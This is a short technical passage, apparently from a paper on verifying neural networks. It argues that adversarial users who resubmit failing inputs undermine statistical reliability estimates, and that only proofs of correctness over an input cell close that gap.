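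A failure rate of 0.001 in a region means that one in a thousand operational inputs there fails, but a user who finds a failing input can submit it repeatedly. If users who do this send 1% of all inputs, and half of those inputs fail, they add 0.005 to the failure probability. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided activation space, while natural examples are sparse. An attacker can therefore expect to find failures in regions that passed every test.

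Separate limits for each region protect against users who favour certain regions, but not against users who pick out particular inputs within them. Sampling an input cell has the same weakness. A proof that the network gives the correct answer throughout a cell would remove this weakness for that cell, provided that all its inputs share that correct answer. The proofs that the network's answer is constant in an activation region would not remove it, because an attacker can still look for an input there whose correct answer is different.
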